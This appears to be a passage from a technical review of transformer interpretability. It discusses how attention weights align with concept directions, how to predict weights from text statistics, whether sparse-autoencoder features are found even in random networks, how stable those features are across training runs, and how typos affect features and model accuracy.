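In a run with four pairs of declining strength, the strongest pair aligned first. Its left singular vector settled at about step 1,500, and the second pair's at about step 4,000. The second concept vector then abruptly turned perpendicular to the first. Most of the models in earlier sections hold the embeddings fixed, so this turn can't happen in them.

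The different strengths also make the singular value decomposition unique. If two singular values are equal, rotating their two pairs of singular vectors together gives the same matrix. In Kawata and colleagues' task with equally common triggers, all content links are equally strong, so a singular vector need not correspond to any one trigger.

The toy model also leaves out the hardest part of the earlier problems, which is learning the correct attention pattern from prediction errors. Its head receives that pattern as a target. The results show how a head stores a pattern it has learned, but not whether training would produce a useful pattern rather than a spurious one.

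### Sparse scores in Pythia and GPT-2

In a real model, the singular vectors are known but the concept directions are not, so Franco and colleagues test a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of one or two concepts, only the singular vectors for those concepts should contribute much to its attention score. Because softmax attention depends only on differences between scores, they subtract the average score of the other tokens from the token's score. They then split the result into one term per singular value.

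They measure sparsity by dividing the square of the terms' mean absolute value by the mean of their squares. For ten terms, the result is 1 if all are equally large and 0.1 if only one is nonzero. Chance alone would bring it down to about 0.41 for a large number of terms if both projections in each term were independent Gaussian numbers and all singular values were equal.

The task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is "Ann". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that matter for this task. In Pythia-160M, the terms in these heads became much sparser over training, though not in every head. By the end of training, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full score difference. In GPT-2, a few terms were also enough in most cases, based on averages over 128 prompts.

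This count can be misleadingly low when some terms are negative, because it stops as soon as the largest positive terms reach the total. With terms of 3, 2, −2 and −2, the total is 1 and the count is one, although all four terms are of similar size. The sparsity measure doesn't have this problem, because it uses absolute values.

A few very large singular values could also produce sparse scores without any alignment. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the increase in sparsity over training disappeared. In some heads, the largest contributions came from terms with some of the smallest singular values.

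The control shows that the query-key weights fit the hidden states the model produces, but not that a singular vector stands for one concept. A mixture of position and content, as in the induction example, would produce equally sparse scores. Franco and colleagues also think some singular vectors may follow directions that are merely overrepresented in the hidden states. They cite earlier studies in which many of these vectors were interpretable and interventions along them changed the model's performance.

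### Weights predicted from the training text

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) also look for what the weights align with, but they calculate the directions from the text. They study transformers with several attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each word has its own axis, as in Han and Ghoshdastidar's symbol task, but the data can be any text, and all weights train together from small random values.

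Three statistics of the text determine the weights early in training:

- The bigram matrix B contains the frequency with which word j directly follows word i, minus a constant for each i. In TinyStories, "red" has high values for "ball" and "truck".
- The interchangeability matrix BᵀB compares the words that come before i with those that come before j. It links "happy" with "excited", but also with "sad", because the two occur in the same places.
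- The context matrix Φ contains the frequency with which j appears anywhere before i, again minus a constant. It links "fish" with "pond" and "lake".

The output matrix grows in proportion to B, and the value matrices in proportion to ΦᵀBᵀ. The query-key matrices grow in proportion to a matrix Q that combines all three statistics. Q follows the same covariance rule, averaged over a whole corpus, and gives a high score to an earlier word if attending to it would help the current value and output weights predict the next word.

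The sizes follow from the order in which the gradients become nonzero. With step size η, the output matrix is about kηB after k steps. The gradient of the value matrices is proportional to the output matrix, so their coefficient after s steps is s(s − 1)η²/2. The gradient of the query-key matrices contains both factors, k and k(k − 1)/2, and summing their product over s steps gives a coefficient of about s⁴η⁴/8. When sη is 0.1, the three coefficients are 0.1, about 0.005 and about 0.00001. The query-key weights can therefore have a definite direction long before they are large enough to end a plateau.

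These formulas don't distinguish useful associations from accidental ones. In TinyStories, the context matrix links birds with "nest" and "sky", but also with "tweety", presumably the name of a character. If a newspaper's name often preceded the word "good", that association would enter the weights in the same way.

### How long the match lasts

Theorem 4.1 bounds the difference between the real weights and those given by these formulas for a limited number of steps. Im and colleagues tested it on a three-layer model with 200-word sequences, a 3,000-word vocabulary and a step size of 0.005. The theorem's condition limits the guarantee to the first five steps in this setup.

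Even within those steps, the printed bound barely constrains attention. The theorem requires a step size of at least 1/T for sequences of length T, so the permitted error is at least 13s⁵η⁴. The predicted term is at most s⁴η⁴/8 times the norm of Q. The bound would rule out a completely different direction only if that norm exceeded about 100s, which seems unlikely for a matrix of averaged frequencies. The evidence for the attention formula therefore comes from experiments.

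The match there was much better than the theorem guarantees. With the small step size, the cosine between trained and predicted weights never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data. With a step size ten times as large, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

In the second experiment, the loss fell from 8.00, equivalent to guessing evenly among the 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 210. The weights had thus moved well away from their starting point, but the model still predicted text poorly.

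Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, a standard language model with feed-forward layers and many heads. They could not compare its weights with the formulas directly, so they compared the similarities between words that each produced. Early in training, the embeddings agreed strongly with the prediction in every layer, and the attention weights did so in every layer except the first. The agreement then weakened gradually, starting with the earlier layers. They compared individual heads in three layers, and those in the middle layer diverged from each other soonest.

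This is weaker evidence than the cosines from the small model. The comparison uses covariance matrices, which stay the same if one side of the original matrix is rotated. The weights and the formula can therefore agree on which words are similar but differ on which word attends to which. For the layer-wide comparison, Im and colleagues also averaged the attention weights over all heads. The later drift also limits the theory, because a finished model's abilities may depend on what it learned after moving away from these simple statistics.

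### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Most researchers who look for concepts in language models start from the hidden states. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In effect, it fits the sparse concept model to the hidden states. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a modified training method recovers every concept vector if the data come from such a model. The proof can't show that a language model's hidden states meet those conditions.

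To judge a dictionary vector, researchers usually ask a language model to describe the texts that activate it. They then test whether the description predicts activation on other texts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to networks that had learned nothing. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.)

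The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some kept their trained weights, and others had random weights, in some cases with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In many settings, the autoencoders' features received similar interpretability scores in trained and random models, especially in the larger ones. In a control model that gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the scores were close to chance.

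The sparse concept model suggests why this can happen. If an embedding is x = Mz and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the result is (WM)z. The list z of concepts is unchanged, and W maps each concept direction to a new one. An autoencoder can find these new directions even though training did not create them. Heap and colleagues show that random networks with nonlinear layers can also preserve such structure, and may sharpen it, but they do not determine which effect explains their results.

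Most features in random models responded to only one word or a few, which makes them easy to describe. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, a difference the interpretability scores didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Other tests distinguish trained models from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compares trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. On the random model, the autoencoders did about as well as, or worse than, classifiers that read the hidden states directly. The random model still scored better than the trained one on one measure, which the paper attributes to a misleading baseline.

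*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an autoencoder. The table shows its results for three language models and for versions of them with random weights. The last column shows how many of 175 features reached a score of 0.75 in the random-weight version.

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random | Found in random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 |
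| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 |

The random scores exceed 0.5 because the random layers preserve some of the similarity between the input embeddings. An open-ended search through the random models found only one candidate feature, in Mistral, and the words that activated it had no common meaning.

### Random directions in a trained network

An autoencoder's own training raises a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder instead. They started its dictionary vectors at random and kept each vector's cosine similarity to its starting value at or above 0.8. The features still scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The restricted autoencoders also matched ordinary ones in a test of targeted edits,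 such as making the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

However, a limit of 0.8 leaves considerable freedom. A vector can satisfy it and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept direction perpendicular to its starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the vectors completely, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Learned directions therefore matter, but the usual scores remain high with much less learning than one might expect.

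They also tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known concepts of unequal frequency. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the concepts and the fourth recovered 43%. In every case, the recovered concepts were mostly the frequent ones. A model may therefore contain a direction that an autoencoder fails to find.

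The features an autoencoder learns also vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) retrained a large autoencoder on Llama 3 8B from a different random start, and only 30% of its features recurred. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs.

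Removing the features that almost always reappeared increased the model's prediction error far more than removing four times as many features that almost never reappeared. These unstable features often responded to fragments of words. Together they occupied similar subspaces in every run, so the autoencoders seem to divide the same region differently, much as singular vectors with equal singular values can be chosen in different ways within the same subspace.

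A stable feature is less likely to be an accident of the autoencoder's training. But all 96 autoencoders were trained on activations from the same GPT-2 model, so a spurious direction in that model could also be stable.

### Do the features hold up on unfamiliar text?

A direction that training created and that people can interpret still may not generalise, as the positional shortcut in the copying task showed. Testing whether it does requires data from a different distribution.

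Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used typos for this purpose. They trained a small version of GPT-2 letter by letter on TinyStories, which contains almost no misspelled words. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's hidden states and counted the features that were active at least once in a text. The count rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words, and with a typo in every word it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

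In larger models, typos also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

In Llama, the only one of the three models whose hidden states the researchers could read, more features again became active as accuracy fell. Suresh and colleagues call the additional features spurious, meaning that nothing in the input accounts for them. In earlier sections, "spurious" described directions that had a misleading relationship with a label, which this experiment doesn't test for.

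The count also doesn't show that the extra features cause the wrong answers. The toy model's autoencoders were trained only on hidden states from clean text, so they might need more features for any unfamiliar state, whether or not the language model handles it well. A random transformer would be a useful control here too, since it would also pass unfamiliar letter combinations on to the autoencoder.

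A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that the measure reflects something the language model has yet to learn. Suresh and colleagues combined the autoencoder's reconstruction error and the activity of its features into a score, giving more weight to rarely active features. They sorted texts with typos by this score and trained the small GPT-2 further on groups of equal size. Training on the groups above the 70th percentile gave a loss more than 3% lower than training on the lowest group, and it matched the lowest group's loss in two thirds of the steps. The score therefore helps choose training examples, although it doesn't identify which directions in the weights had failed on the misspelled text.
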